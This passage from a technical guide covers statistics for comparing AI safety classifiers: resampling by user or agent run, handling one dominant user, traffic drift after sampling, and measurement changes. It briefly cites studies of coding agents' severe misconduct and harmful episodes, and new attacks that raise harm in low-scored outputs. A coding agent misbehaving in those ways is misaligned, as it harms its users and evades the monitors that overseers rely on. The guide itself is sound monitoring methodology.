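An item in the pool may be one message in a conversation or one step of an agent's run. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected coding sessions from hundreds of users, and one request in these sessions often led to several tool calls. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which drew on those sessions, one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of one type of misconduct. Harmful cases were less concentrated in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, where 30 harmful episodes came from 24 runs.

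At depth 0.01, B's lead of 30 has a traffic-target standard error of about 14.5 if the 210 harmful discordant outputs are independent. If they instead come from 21 agent runs with ten outputs each, nine on A's side and 12 on B's, the standard error is 10 × √21, or about 46, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

For the traffic target, the bootstrap should therefore resample users or runs:

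1. Group the pool by the largest unit that links outputs, such as the user.
2. Draw as many users as the pool contains, at random with replacement. Each brings all of their reviewed outputs, with the original weights. Users with no reviewed outputs take part in the draw but add nothing.
3. Recalculate both classifiers' gains and their difference, and repeat, say, 2,000 times.

This accounts for chance in both who arrived and which of their outputs people reviewed. It suits samples that select each output independently, but is slightly too wide for samples that draw a fixed number of outputs from each stratum.

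For the pool target, the ordinary design-based bootstrap remains correct if the team drew outputs individually, because clustering then doesn't affect which items the team reviews. If the team drew whole sessions and reviewed everything in them, it has to resample sessions for either target.

Resampling users doesn't work well when one user dominates. About 37% of resamples will omit that user, so the results form separate clusters, as they do with the one harmful output in the low stratum. In that case, a team should also report the comparison without that user.

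The gain curve also depends on whether a team flags messages or users. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also notes that signals of risk can be spread over several messages, so reviewers should see enough of the conversation to recognise them, even when the classifier scores one message at a time.

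### Traffic that changes after the sample

A review sample describes the period it came from. If only the mix of scores changes later, the team can estimate the number of harmful outputs in each score band by multiplying the band's old harm rate by its number of new outputs. This fails if the harm rate within a band changes. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why the rate might change, including new attacks and kinds of harm absent from the classifier's training data. Liu warned of the same problem at YouTube, where people might upload more videos of a kind the classifier detects poorly.

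Suppose a new attack adds 200 harmful outputs to the low stratum next month. A's G(0.10) falls from 0.76 to 0.66, but the estimate from the old sample is still 0.76. The change would be hard to detect even with fresh reviews, because the harm rate in the low stratum rises only from one in 300 to one in 180. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, reviewers would need to see about 14,000 low-scored outputs in each of the two months. A team that does 1,000 reviews a month is more likely to learn of the attack from users' reports or a targeted search.

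Regular samples still protect against a different problem, a score that gets worse at finding harm. In Dobi and colleagues' simulations, moderate deterioration widened the intervals by 27% and severe deterioration widened them by 63%. But the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, because the sampling weights reflected the scores in use at the time.

Combining samples from several days narrows the intervals, but by less if the errors on nearby days are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring days and halves with each further day, a weekly average has about 2.4 times the variance it would have if the days were independent.

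Changes in measurement can also look like changes in traffic. Slingshot's language model flagged 576 conversations in September 2025 and 224 in December, but the September count includes conversations flagged in at least one of four runs, while the December count includes only those flagged in at least three. By the December rule, September had 258. To catch such effects, Pinterest calculates its estimates with both the old and new scores whenever it updates the model that guides its sampling. When a policy changes, Pinterest relabels some older samples under the new rules. A team that compares classifiers across months should keep the reviewed outputs as well as their verdicts and weights.
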